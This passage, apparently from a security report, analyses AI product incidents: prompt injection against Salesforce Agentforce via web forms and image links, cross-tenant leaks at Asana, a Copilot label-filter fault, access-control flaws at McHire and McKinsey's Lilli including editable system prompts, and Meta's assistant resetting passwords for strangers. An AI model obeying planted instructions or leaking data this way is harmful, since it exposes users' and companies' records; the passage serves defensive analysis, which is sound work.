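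So the repair blocked one route for data to leave and filtered the others. Strangers could still write text that the agent would read, the model could still follow it, and the agent could still query the rest of the database. Noma left much of the work of securing incoming data to customers. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma advised them to search existing leads for suspicious submissions, validate and clean outside input, and use injection detection on fields that outsiders can fill in. Searching old leads made sense because a record planted before the repair would still be in the database.

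Zenity described the same weakness in August 2025, before ForcedLeak became public. It used the term "Prompt Mines" for instructions that outsiders plant in CRM records through web forms and that do nothing until a user's question brings them into the model's input. In April 2026 Capsule Security also got data out of Agentforce through public forms, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. Salesforce patched that flaw too. SalesBleed followed in September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak was disclosed, and got past the filter that Salesforce had enforced to stop ForcedLeak.

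The filter is still useful, because after 2025 an attacker could no longer rely on the expired domain and had to find a flaw in the filter itself. But such a filter only works if it recognises everything that a browser or Slack will treat as an address, and Salesforce does not control all of that software.

### Removing one condition at a time

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, which he saw in EchoLeak and a dozen other products. He later called ForcedLeak a "classic" case (Willison, in *ForcedLeak*). Zenity's researchers identify almost the same conditions in SalesBleed and warn that they apply to any agent, not just Agentforce, that reads outsiders' records, can query sensitive data and displays links or images.

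The idea is useful because a leak of this kind needs all three conditions, so a company can prevent it by removing any one of them. But removing any of them has a drawback for the company.

If the agent never reads text from strangers, a planted instruction cannot reach it, but salespeople have to read and sort new enquiries themselves, which is a large part of what a sales agent is for. A company could compromise by showing the agent only fields with fixed choices, such as the country or the product. The agent could still send each lead to the right team, but it could not summarise the enquiry or draft a reply. Salesforce also offers a detector for prompt injections, but like Microsoft's classifiers, it only makes a successful attack less likely. The detector was still in beta when PromptArmor described it, and PromptArmor says that Salesforce appears to train AI on the customer's data when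 the detector is on, which may deter some companies.

If the agent can read enquiries but no other records, an injection may succeed without exposing anything worth stealing. However, the agent can then no longer tell a salesperson that the enquirer is already a customer, or that a colleague is negotiating with the same firm. Data masking is a partial version of this restriction. Salesforce can replace names, email addresses, company names and other sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model. PromptArmor recommends masking because a model that never receives a value cannot put it in a web address. The model also cannot use the masked values in its work.

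Blocking the agent's means of sending data out interferes least with its work. Without outside links and images in its answers, the agent can still read the enquiry, check the customer's history and write a summary. The salesperson loses only minor conveniences, such as a link to the enquirer's website or a preview in Slack. Some uses do need outside links, so Salesforce lets administrators approve particular sites, and PromptArmor advises them against approving whole groups of sites where anyone can post content. The limited disruption probably explains why Salesforce chose to block this condition in 2025 and repaired the same control in 2026. It is also the hardest condition to remove completely, as the repeated leaks from Copilot showed. Zenity traces the use of images to leak data back to a demonstration on Microsoft's Bing in June 2023, and the technique still worked on Agentforce three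 years later.

Blocking every route for data to leave would not have stopped the phishing messages in Slack either. Sending them required an untrusted lead and an agent that could post, but no private data or outside server. The lethal trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that passes it may still be able to take harmful actions.

For a sales agent, narrowing data access looks like the best compromise. A salesperson mostly needs to know whether a new lead's company is already a customer and who handles the account. A lookup that returned only those two facts would follow the principle of least privilege and keep deal sizes out of the model's input while the agent was reading a stranger's text. Salespeople could still look up deals themselves, or ask an agent that does not read enquiries.

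## Leaks without an attacker at Asana and in Microsoft Copilot

EchoLeak and SalesBleed both depended on text that a stranger had planted, but business software can also expose data through an ordinary programming error, without an attack. Asana, which sells project and task management software, made such an error in 2025. Another error, in Microsoft Copilot, came to light in early 2026.

### Asana's connector

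On 1 May 2025, Asana released a server that let AI products such as ChatGPT read a company's Asana data, so an employee could ask in plain language which tasks were late. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting models to outside data and tools. On 4 June, Asana discovered that the server could show one customer's data to another. Asana took the server down and restored it on 17 June.

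In a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain", including projects, teams and tasks, to other users of the server. Asana said that no hack was involved. In its report to investors for the quarter ending 31 July 2025, Asana blamed a flaw in its implementation of the feature and again described the data only as "potentially" accessible. Neither document describes the coding error, and Lyons, who covered the flaw for The Register, found no explanation in Asana's public incident report either.

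According to UpGuard, the bug seems to have been in the first release, which would mean about five weeks of exposure. It affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers, according to a figure that Asana gave to the news site BleepingComputer and that TechRadar repeats in *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana notified every company with a user on the connector, so this figure, which is not a count of confirmed leaks, is probably the number of customers who used it.

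Nobody has shown that any user saw another company's data. Asana offered customers logs to help them check, and asked them to review what they had received from the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. That search is harder when a language model has processed the data. Someone who opens another company's project on Asana's website will probably notice, but an AI summary may include a single sentence from that project without naming the company. *NewsBites*, a newsletter from the security-training organisation SANS, therefore advised customers to review AI-generated answers as well as access logs.

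Asana was also slow to tell customers, writing to them on 16 June, twelve days after finding the problem. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of Asana's status notices, shows that the company described the shutdown as "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June.

### Keeping tenants apart

Online business software usually serves many companies, called tenants, from shared machines and often from a shared database. Suppose a bakery chain and a law firm use the same task manager, which keeps both companies' tasks in one table and marks each row with a tenant number, 17 for the bakery. When a bakery employee asks for overdue tasks, the software should request rows that are overdue and belong to tenant 17. If a developer leaves out the second condition, the database also returns the law firm's overdue tasks. It reports no error, and a developer who tests with only one company's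 data will see correct results.

Asana has not said whether its bug worked this way. The SANS editors attribute it to incomplete access control, which let users reach the types of data they were allowed to see, but in other customers' accounts. If the editors are right, the server correctly checked whether a user could read that type of object (the function-level check) but did not establish whose object it was (the object-level check).

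A different model would not have prevented this. The user's question and the model's search request were both legitimate, and the results came back as text. A task from the law firm might not mention the firm, so the model may have no way to tell that it belongs to someone else. A classifier for injected instructions would also have found nothing, because the text contained no such instructions.

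The fix belongs in the application, and it can be simpler than most permission checks. Which employee may see which order depends on the business, but the tenant rule always requires the user's company to match the record's company. Some databases can therefore add this condition to every query automatically, a feature called row-level security, so it applies even if a developer forgets it when building a new connector. Like the patient number in Quarkslab's assistant, the tenant number must still come from the signed-in session, not from the model. Giving each tenant a separate database separates their data more strongly but costs more to run.

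### Permissions in a search index

Even within one company, employees aren't allowed to read every document. Assistants that answer questions about documents usually search an index, a prepared copy of the company's text, because opening every file for each question would take too long. To build the index, a program with a service account reads all the files, splits them into passages and stores these in a form that the software can compare with a question. The document store checks permissions whenever someone opens a file, but that check doesn't cover the copied passages.

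Suppose Maya, who works in sales, asks whether anything is changing at the Berlin office. The index scores each passage by how closely it matches her question, and the three highest-scoring passages come from the items below. Only the human-resources department is allowed to open the closure plan. The company has also decided that its assistant should not use anything labelled confidential, even for people allowed to read it.

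| Item | Match | May Maya open it? | Label | With no filter | With a permission filter | With permission and label filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to close the Berlin office | 0.92 | No | Confidential | Used | Left out | Left out |
| Maya's own email about a Berlin client's contract | 0.81 | Yes | Confidential | Used | Used | Left out |
| Staff newsletter about new desks in Berlin | 0.70 | Yes | None | Used | Used | Used |

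Without a filter, the model receives the closure plan and may reveal to Maya that the office will shut in June, even though the document store would block her from opening the file itself. The index has become a confused deputy, since it has permission to read the plan and Maya does not.

To prevent this, the indexing program stores each file's access list beside its passages, and the search considers only passages the user may open. Filtering after the search picks its three best matches would also protect the plan, but Maya would get only two passages and might miss a permitted one that ranked fourth. Filtering the finished answer is much less reliable, because the model may have paraphrased the secret.

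The copied access list can also go out of date. If human resources removes a manager from the plan's readers in the morning and the index doesn't update until that night, the manager can still get the plan's contents from the assistant all day. Checking permissions in the document store just before passing a passage to the model prevents this but slows each answer.

### Confidential emails in Copilot

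Microsoft 365 Copilot has both kinds of filter. One is the permission check that the EchoLeak email passed. The other is a label filter, which administrators set up through a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a set of rules about where sensitive information may go. A label alone does not keep a file from Copilot. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" even though no rule for Copilot covers that label.

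Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test in which such a policy worked. The tester sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents, which still revealed that the email existed.

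That test took place after a repair. On 3 February 2026 Microsoft told administrators that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite a policy meant to exclude them. It blamed an unspecified "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. In the table's terms, the model received Maya's own email, which the label filter should have excluded.

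The alert log used in The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* shows that Microsoft began deploying a fix within three hours of recording the problem. The company later dated the problem to 21 January. Office 365 for IT Pros gives that as the day customers first reported it, but The Stack could not establish whether the fault also began that day. As of 20 February, according to TechInformed, the fix had reached most but not all affected environments. Some customers therefore had the fault for at least four weeks, and possibly much longer.

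Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations or emails were involved. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft confirms Copilot bug let its AI read sensitive and confidential emails* notes that Microsoft tagged the issue as an "advisory", which usually indicates limited scope or impact. The tag is weak evidence because Microsoft chose it. GMX reports that the notice also appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service staff in England, but that does not show how many of them the fault affected.

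According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is believable because the user had written the emails involved and could open them in Outlook. The Asana bug could expose one company's data to another, but nothing published about the Copilot fault suggests that it showed one employee's emails to another.

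Microsoft's statement adds that its "access controls and data protection policies remained intact". The claim about access controls fits the evidence, since the permission filter, which determines whether a person may read an email, worked. The data protection policies remained intact only in the sense that they still existed, because the label filter, which determines whether Copilot may process an email, failed in two folders.

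The label filter matters even when the person reading a summary wrote the original email. The summary may not carry the original's label, so an employee could paste its contents into an unprotected document without realising where they came from. The filter also limits the damage from prompt injection by keeping labelled emails out of the model's input. While the fault lasted, customers lacked that protection for two folders that often hold sensitive mail. There is no report of an attacker exploiting the fault.

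A label filter is meant to work before the model receives anything, and Microsoft repaired the fault with what it called a configuration update. TechInformed quotes Melissa Ruzzi, director of AI at the security company AppOmni, as saying that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction," which makes it sound as if the model disobeyed the label. Her other advice, to examine how software handles data before passing it to AI, fits the case better.

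Office 365 for IT Pros faults Microsoft's testing, since confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items and checking that folder should have been easy. Customers can run the same check by placing a harmless labelled message in each folder and asking Copilot about it after major updates. They cannot rely on Copilot to warn them when it fails to apply a policy, because the standard notice Microsoft has since announced appears only when a policy has kept content out of an answer.

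### Three things called data leakage

People use "data leakage" for at least three problems, and a repair for one may do nothing for the others.

A model can repeat memorised training data, which is a model-layer problem. According to ITPro, researchers found thousands of corporate secrets in one popular training dataset. Asana warns in its report to investors that information entered into another company's AI could reach outsiders if that company trains a model on it. A trained model has no access list for what it has learned, so its developer has to remove sensitive data before training or retrain without it. A business can at least refuse to let its suppliers train on its data, and it should be careful about training a model on its own documents if employees have different rights to read them.

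Asana's connector may have retrieved data across tenants, and Copilot retrieved labelled emails it should not have. When an application retrieves data it should not, the problem is in the application layer, and whoever runs the retrieval software has to repair it. Asana's customers could only disconnect the server, and Copilot's customers had to wait for Microsoft to fix it.

An assistant can also surface files that a company had already shared too widely. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts take this risk seriously because Copilot, though it shows employees only what they have permission to see, can still show them a great deal. If human resources had accidentally shared the Berlin closure plan with the whole company, Maya would have had permission to open it. Before the assistant, she would have needed to know that the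 file existed and where to find it, but now the assistant finds it when she asks about Berlin.

The permissions themselves are wrong, so neither a better model nor a correct permission filter solves this. The permissions are part of the application layer, but the customer has to change them, not the vendor. That can take a long time in a company with years of shared folders. In the meantime, administrators can use a label policy or Restricted Content Discovery, a Microsoft setting that hides chosen SharePoint document sites from Copilot. With either one, any employee who finds the file another way can still open it. Restricted Content Discovery would not have helped with the confidential emails, because they were in mailboxes, not on SharePoint sites.

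A company investigating a leak can often tell these problems apart if it has logged what the application retrieved. If the secret appears in the answer but nowhere in the model's input, the model either memorised it or made it up. If the secret came from a retrieved file that the employee could not have opened directly, the retrieval software failed. If the employee could have opened the file, the company should check its sharing settings and whether a policy should have kept the file away from the assistant.

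## Records open to the wrong caller at McHire and McKinsey

An AI product has login pages, administrator screens and a database, like any other web application. Someone who gets in through these does not need to trick the model. In this way, researchers got into McHire, a hiring site for McDonald's restaurants, in 2025 and Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, in 2026. Both products had broken object-level authorisation, meaning that the software returned a record without checking whether the caller was entitled to that record.

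### The hiring chatbot at McDonald's

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees use the hiring site McHire, according to Carroll and Curry's *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (2025). IDOR, short for insecure direct object reference, is an older name for a missing object-level check. Applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. The bot collects their contact details, asks which shifts they can work and gives them a personality test. Carroll and Curry, two security researchers, spent a few hours examining the site because they had seen complaints on Reddit about the bot's nonsensical answers.

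They tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed. The bot seemed to choose from prepared responses, which may have limited what an injected prompt could make it do. A tester who examined only the chatbot would have found nothing wrong.

Restaurant owners sign in on a separate page. McDonald's staff are supposed to use single sign-on, which gives them access to many services through one centrally managed company account. But the page also had a link for Paradox.ai's own team, and the researchers logged in there with "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant whose listed employees all worked for Paradox.ai. The login was an authentication failure, but the researchers had not yet seen anyone's private data.

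The researchers then applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and looked at their application from the employer's side. The page requested each applicant's record by number, and theirs was about 64,185,742. When they requested a lower number, the server returned the details of a real McDonald's applicant. It had accepted their login but had not checked whether the applicant had applied to their restaurant. The record included the applicant's name, email address, phone number, home address and answers to the application forms. It also held a token, a string of characters that proves a user has signed in, which would have let the researchers into the applicant's account.

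The missing check was a more serious flaw than the password. Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to any inbox could have retrieved the same data. A restaurant manager with a strong password and a legitimate account could have read about people who had applied to other restaurants. Communications of the ACM's *You Deserve Some Cybersecurity Today* points out that single sign-on would have limited access to McDonald's staff. That would have kept the researchers out but left every applicant's record open to every manager. A rule tying each record to a restaurant, like the rule that keeps tenants apart, would have stopped both the researchers and managers from other restaurants.

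### Sixty-four million reachable, five people viewed

Carroll and Curry put the number of exposed applicants at more than 64 million. They appear to have based this figure on the record numbers, since they did not download the records and count the people in them. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai agreed that the researchers may briefly have had access to all the chat interactions in the McDonald's system. But it said most of those records were not linked to a candidate and contained no personal information. It did not say how many contained personal information. Some people had also probably applied more than once. Sixty-four million is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of accessible records, but probably too high for the number of people.

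Paradox.ai says the researchers retrieved seven records, five of which contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and that no one else saw any candidate's information. The company based this on its records of the test account, which nobody had logged into since 2019. The test account's records cannot show whether someone with an ordinary McHire account had viewed other restaurants' records, which the flaw also allowed, though nobody has reported that this happened.

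Paradox.ai also stressed that the researchers had access to chat interactions, "NOT job applications". The distinction means little on a site where people apply by chatting. The company had a better case when it said that no Social Security numbers were exposed, and the researchers did not claim otherwise.

Carroll and Curry reported the flaws at 5:46 p.m. on 30 June 2025, and the password no longer worked by 7:31 p.m. Paradox.ai confirmed the following evening that it had resolved both issues.

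The reason nobody found the flaws earlier is less clear. Paradox.ai said that its penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system, had all missed the flaw in the endpoint, the server address that accepts requests for applicant records. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that the company had announced two successful security audits in February 2019, the year the test account was last used. Paradox.ai replied that its contractors did not then have to meet its internal security standards.

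Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen hundreds of passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords were still valid, and nobody has linked them to a theft of applicant data. An object-level check limits what a thief can read with a stolen password.

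McDonald's blamed Paradox.ai. Adam Pilton, a security adviser quoted by Communications of the ACM, says customers and vendors are both responsible for default passwords, which often stay in place because each assumes the other will change them. The access check was missing from Paradox.ai's code, so only Paradox.ai could add it. McDonald's could still have tested for the flaw by signing in as one restaurant and requesting an applicant's record from another.

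### Three failed checks in Lilli

McKinsey's staff of more than 40,000 use its AI platform, Lilli, to search the firm's research, analyse documents and discuss their work. On 28 February 2026, a security startup called CodeWall set an AI agent to look for flaws in Lilli. The agent had no login and, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, no human help. CodeWall reports that within two hours the agent could read and write the whole production database. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the model usage cost $20.

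The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require authentication. One of the 22 had a SQL injection flaw that let an outsider run commands on the database. Lilli's developers had protected the endpoint against such attacks, but they had not covered every part of a request. The agent also found that an object-level check was missing, and it combined this flaw with the injection to read individual employees' search histories.

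These failures make one another worse. Without authentication, an endpoint can't identify the caller, so it can't perform an object-level check of which records that caller is allowed to see. SQL injection can bypass existing checks, because they are usually in the application's code and an injected command runs in the database with the application's permissions. The application is then a confused deputy, because an outsider who isn't allowed to read any messages can use the application's access to read every employee's.

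CodeWall published its findings on 9 March. Its main figures describe a very large exposure, but each needs some qualification.

| CodeWall's figure | What CodeWall says about it | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages | Stored as plain text, on a platform where staff discuss strategy, clients and mergers | How many the agent actually read |
| 728,000 files | Includes 192,000 PDFs and 93,000 spreadsheets | Whether an outsider could open the files or only see their names |
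| 57,000 user accounts | "Every employee on the platform" | Why this exceeds the 43,000 or so employees that CodeWall also mentions |

A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files were stored separately and "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). CodeWall had said that the file names were sensitive in themselves and that anyone who knew where to look could download the files from a direct address. It gave no example of a file that its agent had opened.

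### What the investigation ruled out

McKinsey (2026) confirmed a vulnerability in Lilli and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. It also said that its investigation, which an outside forensics firm supported, had found no sign that the researcher or anyone else without permission had seen clients' data or confidential information. McKinsey gave no figures of its own.

McKinsey's and CodeWall's accounts may both be right, because CodeWall emphasised what data was reachable, while McKinsey's investigation looked at what had been accessed. In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up*, the security analyst Kiledjian (2026) distinguishes between data an intruder could reach, data the intruder accessed and data the intruder took away. A database query can return a count of 46.5 million messages without displaying any of them. CodeWall says it limited its access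 to what it needed to confirm the flaws, and it told the Financial Times that its agent stopped by itself once it had found them.

The agent retrieved some live data, including an employee identifier and search histories. Neither necessarily includes client data, though a consultant's searches could easily refer to a client.

Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope "not fully evidenced", because CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of what its agent had retrieved. CodeWall also sells automated security testing, so the report serves as advertising. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's security team had read and amended the report before agreeing on a publication date. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the figures, but this does not mean it endorsed them.

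McKinsey's finding also has limits. Lilli had been running for more than two years, and CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in that time. Showing that nobody else had used the flaw would require good logs for the whole period. Kiledjian considers the nine days between discovery and publication short for a complete forensic review, and McKinsey issued its statement only two days after publication.

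CodeWall's right to run the test is also disputed. Price argues that McKinsey's public policy on reporting flaws amounted to permission. Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not automatically allow someone to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed that McKinsey's policy covered Lilli.

### What accumulates behind an assistant

These flaws could all have occurred in a product without a language model. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the failures "classic AppSec", short for application security. On 31 March CodeWall (2026) reported a similar flaw at BCG, another consulting firm, where a data warehouse endpoint ran database commands for callers who had not signed in. Rai and Kiledjian are right that developers should repair Lilli's flaws as they would in any other software. But the same bug can do more damage in an assistant than in other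 software because of what the assistant's database contains.

A chat log holds whatever people type, whereas an ordinary business database holds what its designers made fields for, such as an address or the size of a deal. People tell an assistant a lot because background improves its answers. A consultant might paste in part of a contract, describe a client's financial trouble and ask whether a merger would help. Previously that material might have been spread across a document store, a mailbox and a few phone calls, with different permissions on each. According to CodeWall, Lilli kept all its conversations in one database as readable text.

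The questions a company's employees ask a chatbot can show competitors what the company is worried about, even if they contain no confidential facts. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* describes a test of Pyxis, a service from the consulting firm Bain for analysing consumer purchases. CodeWall reports finding 159 billion rows of transaction data, with pseudonyms for shoppers, and 9,989 conversations with the service's chatbot. The conversations included questions from employees of consumer brands about their rivals, such as how many customers one company had lost to another. Bain fixed the flaws within two days of the report.

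Customers' conversations accumulate in the same way. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) compares Lilli with Sears Home Services, a US appliance-repair business, where a researcher found three databases that anyone could open without a password. They contained 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. Some ran for hours because recording continued after the call ended, capturing sounds from the customer's home. A company can reduce this risk by recording less and deleting old conversations.

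Lilli's search index was exposed too. CodeWall says it found 3.68 million passages there from the research behind Lilli's answers. A permission filter on the search, like the one that kept the Berlin closure plan from Maya, would not protect these passages from someone who reads the database directly. Storing the original files elsewhere, as McKinsey reportedly did with the 728,000 files, would not protect passages copied from them either.

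### System prompts as data that needs protection

Lilli's database also held its system prompts, which are developers' instructions that the application adds to the model's input. These prompts determined how Lilli answered questions and cited sources, and what it declined to do. CodeWall counted 95 configurations, covering prompts and model settings for 12 types of model. CodeWall says the injection flaw allowed an outsider to rewrite the prompts as well as read them, but does not claim to have changed any.

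If someone had rewritten a prompt to skew financial advice, the application would have loaded the new text the next time it used that prompt. Every consultant relying on it could then have received skewed advice from a tool they trusted. The attacker would not have had to change the model or install new software.

Rewriting a system prompt is in one respect worse than indirect prompt injection. Outside text such as the EchoLeak email has to get past classifiers, and training can make a model give it less weight. A rewritten system prompt replaces the developers' instructions, so a model that is better at following its developers would also be better at following the intruder. Refusal training would probably not help much, since biased valuations are not among the things models learn to refuse.

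CodeWall warns that an attacker could have made Lilli "ignore access controls" by changing its prompt, but that would work only if the controls were in the prompt. An intruder who could edit the prompt of Quarkslab's medical assistant could have deleted the sentence Quarkslab first added to the instructions, but not the later check inside the tool. SRLabs, a security firm that found another AI product's system prompt exposed, notes that developers often put security rules in prompts, such as an instruction never to output raw database entries. Such a rule may be useful as a second line of defence, but the application should not depend on it.

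In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, gave answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on X, the social network, and had circumvented the usual review. The company did not describe a break-in through a database. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that it promised new checks on employees' ability to edit the prompt. The case shows that an edit to the prompt is enough to change a widely used product's answers, but it does not show how easily an outsider could make one. The public noticed this change because the answers were so strange, whereas a small bias in a consultant's market forecast would be much harder to spot.

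CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because a company may log changes to its database or keep earlier versions of its prompts, though neither happens automatically. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the new danger as keeping prompts in the same databases as everything else. Developers normally review code changes before release, but if the prompt is a row in a database, the assistant's behaviour can change without that review.

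Controlling who can change a prompt matters more than keeping it secret, because an outsider who can edit it controls what the assistant tells everyone else. An outsider gains fairly little from reading a prompt unless it contains passwords or trade secrets. After the Grok incident, xAI began publishing its prompts so that the public could comment on every change. Bain had more reason for secrecy because its Pyxis prompt contained proprietary methods, but any signed-in user could read it.

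The same concern applies to instructions stored on an employee's computer. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a package that altered the standing instructions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex to insert advertisements.

Wharton recommends access controls, version histories, integrity checks and audit trails for prompts. In a product like Lilli, the database account that the chat software uses to answer staff questions needs to read the prompts but not change them. If that account had read-only access to the prompts, an attacker could still use an injection flaw in the chat software to read them, but could not rewrite them through that account. Developers could make changes through a separate account after a review. The application could also compare each prompt with an approved copy before using it, as long as the copy is stored where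 the chat software cannot change it.

Wharton also advises that, after a break-in, companies ask whether anyone altered the model's behaviour and whether they need to recheck its earlier answers. For Lilli, that would mean comparing all 95 configurations with trusted copies and, if one had changed, finding the work consultants had based on it. McKinsey's public statement covers access to client data but does not mention the prompts.

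## Actions open to the wrong caller at Meta and ServiceNow

The flaws in McHire and Lilli mostly exposed records to unauthorized people. When an assistant can also carry out actions, a missing check can let the wrong person change something. In spring 2026, outsiders used an AI support tool at Meta to take over other people's Instagram accounts. A few months earlier, ServiceNow, which sells software for help desks and other internal work, had fixed a flaw that let an outsider pose as a company's employee and direct that company's AI agents.

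### Password resets sent to strangers

In March 2026 Meta extended its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. The assistant could reset passwords, and 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the product page's promise of "Solutions, not just suggestions." Users needed such a tool because recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of back-and-forth with an automated ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

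Account recovery is hard to secure because the person asking for help cannot sign in. Websites commonly send a reset link to the email address on file and treat access to that mailbox as proof of identity. Anyone can request a reset for any account, but only someone who can open the owner's mailbox can complete it.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that the company's system failed to verify that the address a person gave matched the one on the account. The system sent the reset link to the new address when it should have rejected the request. Whoever received the link could set a new password.

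A video of the attack shows a slightly different exchange. According to a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the assistant sent a verification code to the new address and offered a password reset once the hacker repeated the code. This proved only that the hacker could open the mailbox he had just named, not that the mailbox was connected to the account.

Comparing the new address with the one on file would have stopped this, at some cost to honest users:

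| Who asks for a reset | Address given | Without the comparison | With the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | On file | The owner gets the link | The owner gets the link |
| The owner, who has lost her old mailbox | New | The owner gets the link | The system rejects the request |
| A stranger | On file | The owner gets a link she did not ask for | The owner gets a link she did not ask for |
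| A stranger | New | The stranger gets the link | The system rejects the request |

An account owner who has lost access to her email makes the same request as a thief, and the two cannot be reliably told apart by their wording. She needs another way to prove her identity, such as an official document. The blog that Krebs on Security quotes lists relinking a lost email address among the jobs Meta wanted the assistant to handle, so rejecting all such requests would defeat part of its purpose.

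### Up to 20,225 accounts

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, and dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May. The total is a maximum, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security, says Meta notified "at least" that many people. Meta counted users without two-factor authentication whose passwords someone had reset through the tool and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. SecurityWeek notes that some of them may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

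The start date is less certain. Quartz (2026) reports that 404 Media found discussion of the flaw on Telegram dating back to March, the month of the assistant's wide release. Word spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May, the same day Meta discovered the attacks. The timing suggests that this publicity alerted Meta, though the company has not said how it found out.

The 20,225 accounts would average about 450 a day over the 45 days from 17 April to 31 May, although the daily number may have risen sharply once the method became widely known. The Stack Overflow article *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that close monitoring could have caught the attacks much earlier, because the tool kept performing the same privileged action on unrelated accounts.

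Someone who took over an account could read its direct messages, contact details and date of birth, and reach linked services. Meta says it does not know what information, if any, the intruders looked at. Many seem to have wanted the accounts themselves, since short usernames sell for high prices. The hackers behind the Telegram video claimed to have taken short usernames worth more than half a million dollars in total. Others posted pro-Iranian images on the account of John Bentivegna, the chief master sergeant of the US Space Force. Most reports also count the dormant Obama White House account among the victims. Meta confirmed that the account was hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

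Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at sign-in, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. An attacker could use the flaw to get a new password but not the second proof, so two-factor authentication could keep the attacker out even after the password changed. Meta says outsiders could log in only where the owner had not turned it on. The hackers who released the video also said their method failed on protected accounts. Krebs on Security concludes that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

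However, Android Authority reported that Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, said she lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication on. Nobody has explained how. If the same flaw was responsible, Meta's figure may not be a true maximum, because it excludes such accounts.

Meta says it disabled the tool and removed the faulty code on the day it discovered the attacks. It also cancelled the reset links the flaw had produced, put the affected accounts behind a security check and told their owners to choose new passwords. On 1 June its spokesperson Andy Stone said the company had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and people on the same Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Neither proves that the flaw survived, since thieves have other ways to take Instagram accounts and the people on Telegram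 had stolen usernames to sell. But no independent source has confirmed when the attacks stopped.

Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to make the system check addresses properly against existing account information. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

### A fooled model or a faulty check

Early coverage described hackers tricking a chatbot. In a Reuters report published by Inside Retail, security experts linked the attack to prompt injection. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, compared it to a scam targeting an agent. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher who spoke to Krebs on Security, likewise thought AI bots were as vulnerable to persuasion as human support staff.

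Meta gives a different explanation. It writes that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames "a bug in a separate code path" for the failure to verify the address. By this explanation, another part of the software, not the model, was supposed to check whether an address belonged to an account, and that part failed.

There is little public evidence of prompt injection. Nobody planted text for the assistant to find, which rules out indirect prompt injection. Meta has not published its instructions to the model and declined to give Reuters more details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the hackers' messages overrode those instructions. But the published request only asks for the change and makes no visible attempt to override anything. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, doubts that it qualifies as prompt injection and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to a function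 that could take over an account in one step.

"Confused deputy", the term Stack Overflow uses, fits better. The stranger had no right to reset the owner's password, but the support system did, and it used that right for the stranger. The term is consistent with Meta's account, since the bug explains why the system acted for the stranger. Stack Overflow goes slightly beyond the evidence when it writes that the address check "never ran". Meta says only that the system did not properly verify the address, so the check may have been missing from that route, or it may have run and given the wrong result.

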